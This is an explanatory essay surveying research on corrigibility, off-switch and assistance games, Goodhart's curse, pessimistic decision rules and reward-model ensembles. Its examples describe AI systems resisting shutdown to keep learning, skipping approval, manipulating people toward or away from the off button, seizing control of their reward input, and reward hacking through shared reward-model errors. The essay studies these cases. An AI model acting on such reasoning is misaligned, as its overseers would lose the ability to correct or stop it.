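*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and infers from them what the person wants. If she sometimes gives bad orders, a robot with a correct model of her can do better by occasionally disobeying. But a robot whose model left out some of the features she cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features was more obedient than it needed to be, but still did better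 than one that always obeyed. This suggests that it is safer for Armstrong's list to include too many variables than too few.

They also propose a way for the robot to detect that its model may be missing features. The robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks how often its own estimate, based only on a person's first order, would have led it to follow that order. With the estimation method they recommend, the estimate should lead it to obey nearly every time. If it doesn't, the model is probably missing features, and the robot should keep obeying.

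### When the judge knows less than the robot

Even a perfectly rational person can be the wrong one to decide if she lacks information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI assistant has code that will delete some files. The user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

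| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can only average over the two kinds of code. The average is −1 on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. This policy is worth 1 overall.

The user and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user then knows that any request concerns modern code, so she can agree on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0. This policy is worth 1.75, more than any other, but the user can no longer stop the assistant from running legacy code on the wrong system.

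If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision correctly, which would be worth 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that partial remedies, such as giving the person more information or allowing the two limited communication, sometimes make the best policy less deferential. This is a problem for the whole approach, because people worry most about being able to shut down AI systems that know much more than they do.

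Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave's *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* relaxes other assumptions, including the assumption that questions place no burden on the person. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for assistance games, and an AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down.) If the burden on the person's time and attention is more than 0.40, the robot with a standard deviation of 2 should act without asking. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a burden of 0.005 is enough.

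Another assumption is that the game has only one round. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. If the robot proposes the bad action first and the person tells it to shut down, the robot has a reason to stay on and propose the other. Giving her a third reply, "wait", removes this reason, since she can save "off" for when she wants the robot to shut down. Freedman and Gleave add that the robots in their examples usually fail fairly safely, by pausing or looking for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the action that the person rejected.

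That reassurance holds only if the robot's beliefs about V are reasonable. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues that people should be able to redirect a system even if its code has errors. In the off-switch game, the robot defers because of its beliefs about V, and a programming error could make those beliefs wrong. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, therefore makes deference a separate part of the utility function and ranks it above the task reward, so that deference no longer depends on the agent's uncertainty.

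## Is uncertainty about the objective enough to defeat Goodhart's curse?

An agent can defeat Goodhart's curse by being uncertain about its objective if its hypotheses include the true value V and its evidence can identify V. Researchers disagree about how close a real system could come to meeting these conditions, and about how bad the results would be if it fell short. Stuart Armstrong is the most optimistic. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky think the uncertainty tends to disappear or be outweighed when people need it most.

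### How much does the agent need to know?

Armstrong contrasts AI systems with employees. A company's owners know roughly what success means but can't measure it, so they reward the manager for a higher share price. Because the manager has aims of her own, a more subtle target would only give her more room to misbehave. An AI's objective is whatever its designers gave it, so they can give it their best guess at V along with everything they know about how that guess might be wrong. If they do this well, he writes, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all". He concedes that people are probably also uncertain in ways nobody can yet imagine, and that the AI's model might not cover these.

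Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* considers an agent that knows only that its proxy is imperfect. The true objective is V = U + W, where U is the proxy and W is a correction that the agent doesn't know. If every possible W is as likely as its negative, the average V of any policy equals its U. The agent then maximises the proxy, just as it would if it believed the proxy was perfect.

People usually know more than that. Armstrong imagines a nail factory where V is the number of true nails and U is the number of straight pieces of metal. As the factory takes over the world's metal, U climbs and V collapses. Nobody would want the opposite correction, which would make the true value 2U − V (twice the pieces of metal minus the nails), so the possible corrections are not symmetric. We expect maximising the proxy to be worse than some ordinary default policy.

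Suppose the default policy scores 10 on U and is worth 10. The policy with the highest U scores 100, and its correction is either +150 or −150. With even odds it is worth 100 on average, so the agent picks it. If the agent also knows that this policy is worse than the default, it can rule out +150, which would make the policy worth 250. The policy must then be worth −50, and the agent avoids it. Armstrong adds that a more powerful agent learns more from knowing this. If the agent could reach a score of 1,000, the correction would have to be below −990.

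The first commenter on the post objected that the agent can look for a quite different policy that also scores very high, and what it knows about the first policy may not apply to the second. In the example, a policy that scores 99 in a different way might still have a correction of +150 or −150, so it is worth 99 on average and the agent picks it. The designers could extend the assumption to every policy with a suspiciously high score, but the commenter thinks this is probably just a complicated way to specify a satisficer, an agent that stops once a result is good enough.

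Another commenter shows that an agent can know a lot about its proxy's flaw and still not know when to stop optimising the proxy. In a model much like Neth's example of happiness and beauty, an agent that knew it had missed one feature, and that resources were limited, would still need to know how large the limit was and how much the missing feature mattered. If the missing feature were worth less than the one in the proxy, the agent should never stop optimising the proxy.

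### When ignoring an objective is the right choice

In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong argues that it can be right to ignore a plausible objective completely. A robot stands between two squares. It assigns a 50.1% chance to people wanting it on the left square and a 49.9% chance to them wanting it on the right, and it can't find out more. It goes left and stays there, because walking back and forth would waste turns between the squares. Even someone who wanted the robot on the right would have approved of this rule before knowing which objective would be judged more likely.

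Armstrong concludes that we fear such behaviour because we know things about our values that the example leaves out. He lists conditions under which we shouldn't fear it unduly. The agent has to weigh all its candidate objectives instead of pursuing only the likeliest. The right objective has to be among them, and it can't be given a lower probability just because it is complicated. He thinks this condition is the hardest to ensure. All the candidates need a common scale, since otherwise the agent will put most of its effort into one that allows enormous scores in strange situations. If people value each further unit of something less than the last, the agent has to know this.

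Diminishing returns can change the robot's behaviour even when they are slight. Suppose after n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1). Armstrong shows that the robot then keeps returning to both squares forever, whatever odds it gives them. If it is 90% sure about the left square, then after about 3,000 turns there, another is worth less to it than an early turn on the right, ignoring the turns lost in crossing.

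### Mixing wrong objectives

Demski replied to Armstrong in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). He asks why an average of several nearly right objectives would be safe to optimise hard if a single one is not. The average is another nearly right objective. It may be closer to V and so withstand more optimisation before it fails, but he sees this as a difference of degree.

Averaging over the hypotheses does give the agent a reason to hedge, since a plan loses points if even one hypothesis scores it very low. Demski thinks this incentive is weak. Suppose every hypothesis scores plans from 0 to 1, and the true objective has a probability of 20%. One plan scores 0.7 by every hypothesis. Another scores 0 by the true objective and 0.95 by all the rest, so its average is 0.76, and the agent chooses it. The agent is guaranteed to avoid plans that the true objective scores at 0 only if that objective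 has a probability above one half. A plan it scores at 1 then averages more than 0.5, while any plan it scores at 0 averages less.

This is the worst case. Demski expects plausible hypotheses to overlap, because each became plausible by fitting the same evidence about what people want. He also points out that we can't dismiss the worst case as an unlikely coincidence without knowing something about what highly optimised plans look like.

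A commenter argued that a mixture of measures does help when designers are unsure what causes what. An AI that maximised endorphins might fill the universe with drugged rats. If half the weight went to a second measure that requires genuine satisfaction with life, a plan that made people satisfied would score fairly well on both measures, since satisfied people also produce endorphins, while the rats would score well on only one.

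Demski answered with the example of an AI that thinks people want either paperclips or staples, with equal probability. It might look for a "stapleclip" that serves as both, but an object with two functions might take more material. Suppose the AI can make 100 paperclips, 100 staples, any mixture that adds up to 100, or a smaller number of stapleclips. The table gives the average value of each plan, first if value is proportional to the number of useful items, then if it is the square root of that number.

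| Plan | Value proportional to number | Value is the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 100 paperclips | 50 | 5.0 |
| 50 paperclips and 50 staples | 50 | 7.1 |
| 40 stapleclips | 40 | 6.3 |
| 60 stapleclips | 60 | 7.7 |

In the proportional case, an AI that can make only 40 stapleclips will gamble. At exactly even odds, splitting production evenly between paperclips and staples is no worse than making only one of them, but at 51% odds for paperclips, its best plan is to make only paperclips. If the AI can make 60 stapleclips, it hedges, because 60 is more than the 50 it would expect from gambling at even odds.

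With the square root, the AI hedges in both cases. It splits its material if it can make only 40 stapleclips and makes stapleclips if it can make 60. Armstrong makes essentially this point in his reply to Demski. He says the half-weight argument holds only if V is roughly proportional to resources, and that if V falls steeply when something important is missing, the losses will probably be limited. His 1,005-variable model depended on a square root in the same way.

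However, diminishing returns protect an unlikely objective only a little. If the AI is 90% sure that people want paperclips, the best split under the square root is about 98.8 paperclips and 1.2 staples. If people wanted staples after all, they would get 11% of the value they could have had. So Armstrong's condition that the true objective shouldn't have an unduly low probability still matters.

Demski was reluctant to rely on assumptions about resources. He mentioned that the hypotheses could instead be combined by multiplying their scores, each raised to the power of that hypothesis's probability. A plan that scores 0 under any hypothesis then scores 0 overall, so the AI would never sacrifice one objective completely. He expected this rule to have its own problems. An obvious one is that even a foolish hypothesis with a tiny probability could rule out every plan that scores 0 under it.

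### Why not just ask?

All these examples assume that the AI can't learn any more. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, makes this point about Armstrong's robot and says that an agent that can gather information should almost never treat its current best guess as fixed. Armstrong agrees. In the paperclip case, an AI that learned which item people wanted could make 100 of it instead of averaging 50, so it should be willing to give up as many as 50 items to find out.

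John Maxwell, a commenter on Demski's essay, built a defence on this. He would start with a set of hypotheses wide enough to contain the true objective, then have the AI narrow it down by asking people questions. Every hypothesis would favour plans similar to ones people had already judged good. The hypotheses would disagree about a strange plan, so the AI would gain a lot by asking people first.

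Demski accepts this for moderately intelligent systems. But each further question is worth less than the last, and the AI will stop asking when an answer would take more resources than it is worth. His extreme example is using a galaxy's resources to study ever finer details of human preferences. Eventually, no evidence worth gathering will distinguish the remaining hypotheses, and the AI will then optimise their average as hard as it can. Strange plans far outnumber familiar ones, and their scores vary more between hypotheses, so some strange plans will score extremely well on most hypotheses and terribly on a few.

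Maxwell asked why an intelligent system would have ruled out the hypotheses that would reveal the problem. Demski replied that it wouldn't need to, because the other hypotheses could outweigh them. Having the AI ask questions, as Maxwell proposes, would still prevent many mistakes, so the disagreement is mainly about what a very capable AI should do once it stops asking. Maxwell was inclined to let it maximise expected value, though he was open to a more conservative rule. Demski thinks the case for maximising expected value is unproven, and suggests that better knowledge of the objective justifies more optimisation pressure, but not unlimited pressure. He sees some promise in agents that choose partly at random.

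### Realizability and calibration

A common defence of objective uncertainty is that the best an agent can do is quantify its uncertainty and maximise expected value. Demski agrees that this would be true if the true objective were drawn from the agent's probability distribution. All four forms of Goodhart's law would then disappear, because the distribution would already allow for every extreme case and every adversary. But an agent is a small part of the world it models, so its distribution has to leave things out.

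Many guarantees for Bayesian methods therefore rest on a weaker assumption, called realizability, that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is true. If none is true, the agent's beliefs may never settle, however much evidence it sees. Suppose a woman likes variety and chooses tea or coffee at random each morning. Her robot considers only two hypotheses, that she prefers tea and chooses it 80% of the time, or that she prefers coffee and chooses that 80% of the time. Each cup of tea multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by four, and each cup of coffee divides them by four.

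After 100 mornings, one drink will typically be ahead by about eight cups. The robot will then give odds of about 65,000 to 1 in favour of a false hypothesis. Later the other drink will take the lead, and the robot will become just as sure of the opposite. At nearly every stage, it will be too confident to see any point in asking her.

Calibration is different from Bayesian updating. An agent is calibrated if options it values at 0.8 are worth 0.8 on average, and the same holds at every other level. Demski imagines an AI whose estimates above 0.99 are nearly always too high, with the true values averaging 0.5. A calibrated learner would notice the pattern and mark those options down, so it would then favour options with estimates of about 0.989. A Bayesian agent might never do this, because "my highest estimates are too high" is a claim about its own estimates, and that claim may not correspond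 to any of its hypotheses about the world.

Demski once claimed that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional Goodhart, the form in which selection favours random error. He withdrew the claim in this essay because the proof that shrinkage removes disappointment assumes the agent's prior is correct. He thinks calibration protects much better against this form, and he sees a hint of it in Armstrong's robot, which noticed that people's corrections always fell short. But calibration needs a track record, so it offers little protection against extremal Goodhart, where the agent reaches values it has hardly ever seen.

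Armstrong accepts that his approach needs realizability, and he tries to secure it by defining the right objective as whatever a specified process would construct from evidence about people, given certain assumptions about how that evidence bears on their values. The output of the process is then automatically among the hypotheses, provided the set of hypotheses is large enough. This moves the difficulty to choosing the process, because a badly chosen one would construct something other than V.

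Maxwell proposed a weaker requirement. The true objective need not be among the hypotheses if every plan that is unacceptable under it is also unacceptable under at least one of them. Demski thought this might be worth formalising. It wouldn't help an agent that maximises the average score across the hypotheses, though, because high scores under the others can outweigh a low score under one.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic doubt that people may not have utility functions at all. An assistance game assumes that a person has one and allows for uncertainty only about which one it is. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them. If he was right, the function that the robot tries to learn doesn't exist. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* defends a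 form of assistance game that partly meets this objection by allowing for incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked.

### When learning removes the caution

Yudkowsky's objection applies even if the agent is a perfect learner. An uncertain AI is cautious where it thinks its estimate U may differ from the formal target T, but people need it to be cautious where U differs from V. The approach works only if these are mostly the same places. This may be true at first if T is something like "whatever generalises from these labelled examples" and the AI sees that it has few examples of a certain kind.

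As the AI learns more about T, it becomes less cautious. If the designers defined T badly, the AI will eventually be confident about options that T overrates, and a wide search for high U will find them.

He imagines an AI whose designers define human values in terms of human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats what people say and do as evidence about T, so it listens when they warn it that killing the cat is bad. Later it scans a brain in full detail and finds that, under T as the designers wrote it, it should give people heroin. People shout "stop!", but the AI already knows everything about brains that it needs to evaluate T, so it learns nothing from the shouting.

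For example, suppose people protest 90% of the time when T forbids a plan and 30% of the time when T favours it. If the AI starts with a 50% belief that T favours the heroin plan, a protest lowers this to 25%, which gives the AI good reason to stop. After the scan, its belief is 99.99%, and the same protest lowers it only to 99.97%. The AI reasons correctly both times. The protests are evidence that T is the wrong target, but the AI can't use them that way because its hypotheses don't include that possibility.

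### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky applies this to the off switch in his argument about "fully updated deference". An uncertain AI is supposed to accept being switched off because people know something about its objective that it doesn't. But it may do better to learn what they know and then carry on without them.

The blogger Scott Alexander explains the argument in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley.) In his example, an AI thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, but doesn't know which. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer screams and tries to switch it off. The AI concludes that people don't want blue paperclips, and now considers red paperclips and yellow staples equally likely.

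Suppose the right item is worth 100 to the AI and the wrong one is worth nothing, so guessing between them is worth 50. If people switch the AI off, they will pursue their own goals, and it expects the result to be worth 60 by its target. Being switched off is therefore better than guessing. But if the AI can stay on and find out the answer, and doing so reduces the value by 5, staying on is worth 95, so the AI should resist being switched off. With a million hypotheses, a guess would be nearly worthless, but staying on to learn would still be better than being switched off if learning still reduced the value only slightly.

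An AI that foresees this has a reason to protect itself while it is still uncertain. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their colleagues saw part of the problem. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), they noted that a robot with other sources of the same information might disable its off switch, learn, and only then decide.

Alexander published an exchange about this between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell replied that the AI shouldn't assume it can always stay on and keep observing. If that might do harm, for instance because the robot is blocking a railway line, the robot should let people veto it too. He sees no problem if observing is certain to be harmless. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops observing when it expects no more useful evidence, not when it becomes certain, and that it can predict when this will happen. Russell's reply works as long as the AI can learn something from people's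 decisions that it can't learn more easily in another way. That might not remain true for long if the AI is very capable.

Russell also objected that the AI in the example is completely sure of something absurd, which could only happen if its designers had given zero probability to everything except a few kinds of office supplies. He argued that if the hypotheses left out V but included an objective that differed from it by 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. Yudkowsky expects that any rule anyone can currently state would lead, after all the learning, to an average objective far from human values.

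The 99.9% figure depends on what "differs by 0.1%" means. If it means that optimising the wrong objective loses 0.1% of V, then Russell's conclusion is true by definition. But designers can't check that directly. They can check whether two objectives agree in ordinary cases, but an objective that leaves out one feature in a thousand may agree with V almost everywhere, and optimising it may still drive that feature to its minimum. Whether this loses 0.1% of V or nearly all of it depends on how fragile V is.

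Alexander thinks the main question is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. If V is among the hypotheses and the AI can identify it, an AI that refuses to be switched off may be right to refuse, because it will serve people better than they could serve themselves. If V is missing, the AI will refuse with the same confidence, and people will be unable to fix the mistake. The off switch is useful mainly in the second case, so an argument for deference that assumes the hypotheses include V covers the case where people need the switch less.

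Russell thinks having the AI search for human values is real progress. He compares it to writing an algorithm that finds square roots, which nobody would call avoiding the problem. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning values is probably much simpler than the values themselves, but he denies that using such a rule makes an AI easier to switch off.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, restates the problem in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a reprint of online material for its 2025 book. In the simplest version, an AI pursues a task until someone presses a button, and then shuts down. If the AI expects a higher score from the task than from shutting down, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If it expects a lower score, it has a reason to scare them into pressing it. Designers could set both scores to 50, but a setback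 that cut the task's expected score to 30 would give the AI a reason to get the button pressed.

MIRI held workshops on the problem, but nobody found a good solution. MIRI admits that the world has put little effort into the question, so these failures are only weak evidence that no solution exists.

### Could designers make the uncertainty permanent?

If the trouble begins when the AI becomes sure of T, designers might choose a T that no AI could ever be sure of. Yudkowsky objects that if nothing the AI can observe is evidence about T, then human behaviour isn't either, so the AI has no more reason to heed a shout of "stop!" than it had after the brain scan. It optimises the average of its hypotheses about T, which is a fixed objective.

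Designers could instead make the AI so risk-averse that its permanent uncertainty keeps it away from anything V might forbid. It might then never act, because almost any action is bad under some hypothesis about V. Yudkowsky expects that its programmers would eventually lose patience and switch off the caution in cases that seemed safe, and the AI's search would then find the flaws in their definition of "safe".

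A middle course would have to leave the AI uncertain enough to listen to people but not so uncertain that it can't act. This is logically possible, but it requires human behaviour to keep supplying information that the AI can't get elsewhere, which becomes harder to arrange as the AI gets better at predicting people.

Armstrong proposes a different kind of permanent uncertainty, which he calls fuzziness. He compares it to the boundary of a concept such as "dog", which would stay vague even for someone who knew every fact about the universe. He doesn't claim that a fuzzy objective would make an AI accept correction, and describes his design as closer to an AI that has little impact on the world.

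### Assistance games since 2025

Another of MIRI's complaints, in Alexander's account, was that nobody knew how to make a modern AI play an assistance game. Developers train such systems by rewarding outputs, and that process has no obvious place to specify uncertainty about an objective. Russell replied that this was a limit of deep learning and that future systems might combine it with methods people can program more directly.

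*The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero as the first scalable method for solving assistance games. The method produced an effective assistant in the building game Minecraft, where the person could have any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. This is good evidence that an AI can act sensibly under enormous uncertainty about what someone wants, but much weaker evidence about realizability, because designers can describe the possible goals in Minecraft far more completely than they can describe human values.

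The philosophical case for deference has become weaker. Sven Neth, in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), gives two reasons why an uncertain AI might not defer. It might not value learning, in which case the information in a person's veto gives it no reason to wait for one. Or it might value learning but doubt that it would learn people's actual preferences. *The Veto Variable* adds that inferring both what a person wants and how rational she is from her behaviour requires assumptions about one of them, and an AI with the wrong assumptions could misread her however long it observed her.

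Some researchers now design for human control without relying on the AI's doubts about its objective. Nayebi's ranked utilities, for example, put deference above the task. *The Oversight Game* addresses when to use human oversight if people can check only some of what an agent does, and its agent doesn't try to learn the person's reward function.

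## Should a cautious AI plan for the worst plausible objective?

An AI that averages over its candidate objectives will accept a plan that scores badly on one of them if it scores well enough on the others. Pessimistic rules limit this by giving low scores more weight than averaging does. These rules vary in strictness and can lead to different plans.

Suppose an AI has to decide what to build on a field. It thinks people care mainly about homes (50% likely), green space (40%) or an old burial ground in one corner (10%). A tower block would leave the graves alone, while a garden suburb would cover the whole field.

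| Plan | Score if homes matter | Score if green space matters | Score if the burial ground matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower block | 100 | 10 | 40 |
| Garden suburb | 60 | 50 | −100 |
| A few cottages | 20 | 30 | 30 |

Let Uⱼ(a) be the score of plan a under candidate objective j. Let M(a) be the average of these scores, weighted by probability, and S(a) their standard deviation. Three pessimistic rules are:

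- Maximin picks the plan with the highest minimum score, minⱼ Uⱼ(a).
- A lower-confidence-bound rule picks the plan with the highest M(a) − k × S(a), where k sets how much uncertainty counts against a plan.
- A threshold rule lists the objectives from most to least probable and stops once their total probability exceeds β. It then picks the plan with the highest minimum over that list.

The next table uses k = 1 and β = 0.85, so the threshold rule considers only homes and green space.

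| Plan | Average | Maximin | Lower confidence bound | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower block | 58 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Garden suburb | 40 | −100 | −7 | 50 |
| A few cottages | 25 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Averaging picks the tower block, the threshold rule picks the suburb, and the other two rules pick the cottages.

Maximin ignores probabilities. Even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that people cared about the burial ground, it would choose the cottages, worth about 24 on average, over the suburb, worth about 56. The threshold rule has the opposite problem of giving no weight to the −100, because the burial ground falls just outside its list. With β at 0.95, the burial ground would be on the list and the rule would choose the cottages too.

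The lower confidence bound picks the tower block if k is below about 0.87. It can also lower a plan's rating because the plan scores better under one objective. Suppose k is 2 and a new design raises the tower block's score for homes from 100 to 150. The tower block's rating falls from −28 to −52, although the new design is at least as good under every objective.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several such rules from one formula, which rates a plan at:

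−c × log(average of exp(−U/c))

When c is very large, the rating is the plain average of a plan's scores, and as c approaches zero it becomes the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the rating equals their mean minus their variance divided by 2c. In the field example, the tower block wins with a rating of 41 when c is 50, but the cottages win by 24 to 19 when c is 10. Under this formula, raising one of a plan's scores never lowers its rating.

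### Armstrong's case against a hard minimum

In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong argues that maximin throws away what people know about trade-offs. He sorts the variables that might matter into three groups. Some are valuable in proportion to their amount. Others are necessary, such as the existence of conscious minds, and the value of the first group vanishes if any of these falls below zero. The last group contains things like suffering, which become disastrous if they go too far in the wrong direction. One candidate objective then has the form:

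V = (sum of valuable variables) × (1 if every necessary variable is at least 0, otherwise 0) − (sum of exp(−v) over the third group)

The AI has a list of candidates for each group but doesn't know which ones belong there. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates for the second group are necessary. Letting one candidate fall below zero then has a 1% chance of destroying everything in the first group. An AI that averages will take that risk for a gain of slightly more than 1%, while an AI that uses maximin won't take it for any gain. In Armstrong's extreme case, only one of a trillion trillion candidates is necessary, but maximin still protects every one as if it were certain to be necessary.

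Maximin does worse when something has already gone wrong. Suppose the valuable variables add up to a million, but one of the 1,000 candidates is already below zero. Some hypothesis treats that candidate as necessary, so the minimum score is 0. Maximin would then take an action that cuts the million to 1 but has a one-in-a-billion chance of repairing the candidate, because that raises the minimum slightly above 0. Averaging over the hypotheses gives an expected value of about 990,000 for doing nothing and about 1 for acting, so it favours doing nothing. The loss from maximin has no upper limit, since it would make the same choice if the million were a trillion.

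Armstrong argues more generally that a good reason for pessimism is also information about what people value. If averaging seems likely to cause some problem, designers can ask how bad the problem is and what they would give up to avoid it, then include the answer in the mixture. The cautious agent in his 1,005-variable model already works this way, since it maximises expected value but believes that V is a minimum.

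He admits that he hasn't fully proved this. He also grants that a crude rule like maximin might be safer in practice, because people may be too clever when they try to write down all their trade-offs. In his own model, if designers put a necessary variable in the merely valuable group, the AI may sacrifice it for more of something else. By contrast, a wrong guess about how many candidates matter mostly rescales parts of the objective.

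Bayesian methods also don't make an AI cautious by themselves. Hahami and colleagues show that in one standard Bayesian derivation of how to train a language model, uncertainty about a response's score raises its rating. If beliefs about the score are normally distributed, the rating is the mean plus the variance divided by 2c. When c is 1, a response with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 gets a rating of 7, compared with 3 under the pessimistic version. The derivation weights scores exponentially, so even a small chance of a very high score can raise the rating substantially.

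### When an adversary chooses the unknowns

A commenter on Armstrong's essay described a case in which planning for the worst case seems right. A vehicle has to cross ground where an opponent has laid a limited number of landmines, some of them duds. The driver can't predict where the mines are, but knows that the opponent placed them to do the most harm, and should therefore plan for the worst distribution of mines.

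For example, suppose a driver must choose between two equally good roads, one of which has a mine that always goes off when a car passes. A driver who thinks the mine is 60% likely to be on the left will take the road on the right. An opponent who can work this out will put the mine on the right and hit the driver every time. Tossing a coin limits the risk to 50% wherever the mine is, but it looks like a mistake by the driver's own estimate, because it raises the risk from 40% to 50%.

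Armstrong could reply that the mixture should include what the driver knows about the opponent. This is true, but the driver would need the worst-case calculation to find the right probabilities, so the prior would still depend on the worst case. How much this matters for AI depends on whether the AI faces anything like the opponent. The errors in an AI's objective usually exist before it starts searching and don't change in response to the search. The landmine argument applies most directly when another agent wants to exploit the objective, though one justification for quantilizers, which choose at random among highly rated actions, also involves a similar adversary.

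### An agent that respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply the threshold rule to an idealised reinforcement learner. Each of the learner's hypotheses is a world-model that predicts its observations and rewards for any series of actions. The learner's uncertainty about its objective is therefore uncertainty about what the reward depends on.

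Suppose two world-models fit everything the agent has seen. Its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are in one model, and on the number someone types at a keyboard in the other. An agent that averages over the models might gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent that considers both models would expect little reward from seizing the keyboard, because the operators would not be satisfied. Cohen and Hutter stress that this part of their argument is informal.

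A pessimistic agent avoids trying new things, so it needs someone to learn from. At each step, it may let a mentor, such as a human, choose the action. To decide whether to ask, the agent:

- draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to how probable it thinks they are;
- calculates X, the value of letting that mentor act in that world;
- calculates Y, the worst-case value of its own best plan;
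- draws a positive random number Z, and asks the mentor if X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0.

Values run from 0 to 1. If X is 0.8, Y is 0.5 and Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent asks 15% of the time.

The main theorem concerns events that have never happened. For every such event E, the agent's hypotheses include a "doom" model that matches the true world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, the doom model makes the same predictions as the true model, so no observation can favour the true model over it. If β is high enough, the doom model stays on the agent's list, so any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then picks another plan or asks the mentor.

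Let w be the probability that the agent gave the doom model at the start. The chance that the agent itself never causes E for the first time is at least:

1 − (1 − β)/w

If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 0.99999999. Designers don't have to describe E or even think of it, but a computer must be able to detect it within certain limits on time and memory. If the mentor would never cause a particular catastrophe, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't either.

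The agent also does at least as well as its mentor in the long run, while the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. In one example where it does better, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, and the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time.

These guarantees have drawbacks. Nobody can compute the agent's choices except with very simple sets of hypotheses. The performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to match its mentor. The true world has to be among the hypotheses, which is the realizability assumption again. No single β covers every event, because events that take longer to describe tend to have doom models with smaller starting probabilities. The theorem applies equally to good and bad precedents, so the agent is as wary of the first cure for a disease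 as of the first catastrophe.

### Ensembles of reward models

In practice, researchers replace the huge set of hypotheses with a handful of reward models, called an ensemble. If the models score a response differently, the system treats its score as uncertain.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with a gold reward model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues had done. They trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and combined their scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They also ran the experiment with a quarter of the labels wrong, to imitate disagreement between human labellers.

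In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, V did not fall under either pessimistic rule, but it did fall under the mean when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 70 to 75% over a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules alone reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty on KL divergence prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to prevent it, which noticeably lowered performance.

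In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found less encouraging results with human preference data. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data but diverged on new responses. When two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

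In a summarisation task, responses chosen by an ensemble with varied pretraining beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that shared its pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so these figures may be too high. Averaging the models' scores usually worked about as well as any other way of combining them, and taking the minimum was generally worse. One reason may be that five models give a poor estimate of spread. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five models is typically off by about 71%.

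Taking the lowest score across reward models can also fail because preference data only determine the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. Each model can therefore add its own constant for that prompt. The lowest score may then come from the model with the lowest constant, even though that constant has nothing to do with the response. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues had to add a term to training that pulled the scores towards zero.

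Even in the most diverse ensembles, the reward models shared errors, and training exploited them. About 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data were lists, but after training against an ensemble, about half of the model's answers were lists. Training for summary quality doubled the length of the summaries, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter and led the model to leave out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded these changes. The reward models had learned from similar data and extrapolated in the same direction when responses differed from that data.

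### Errors that every model shares

Suppose five reward models all give a response a score of 8, but it is really worth 3. The mean and minimum are both 8 and the standard deviation is 0, so every pessimistic rule also gives the response an 8. Five accurate models would produce the same scores for a response that is really worth 8.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that this is a limit on any method that uses only the models' scores. Suppose each of J models makes an error that is the sum of a shared part C and an independent part of its own, I. Then:

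- variance of the error in the mean score = Var(C) + Var(I)/J
- average disagreement = Var(I) × (J − 1)/J

The shared error doesn't appear in the second line. If both variances are 1 and there are five models, the error in the mean has a variance of 1.2. Without shared error it would be 0.2, but the average disagreement would be 0.8 in both cases.

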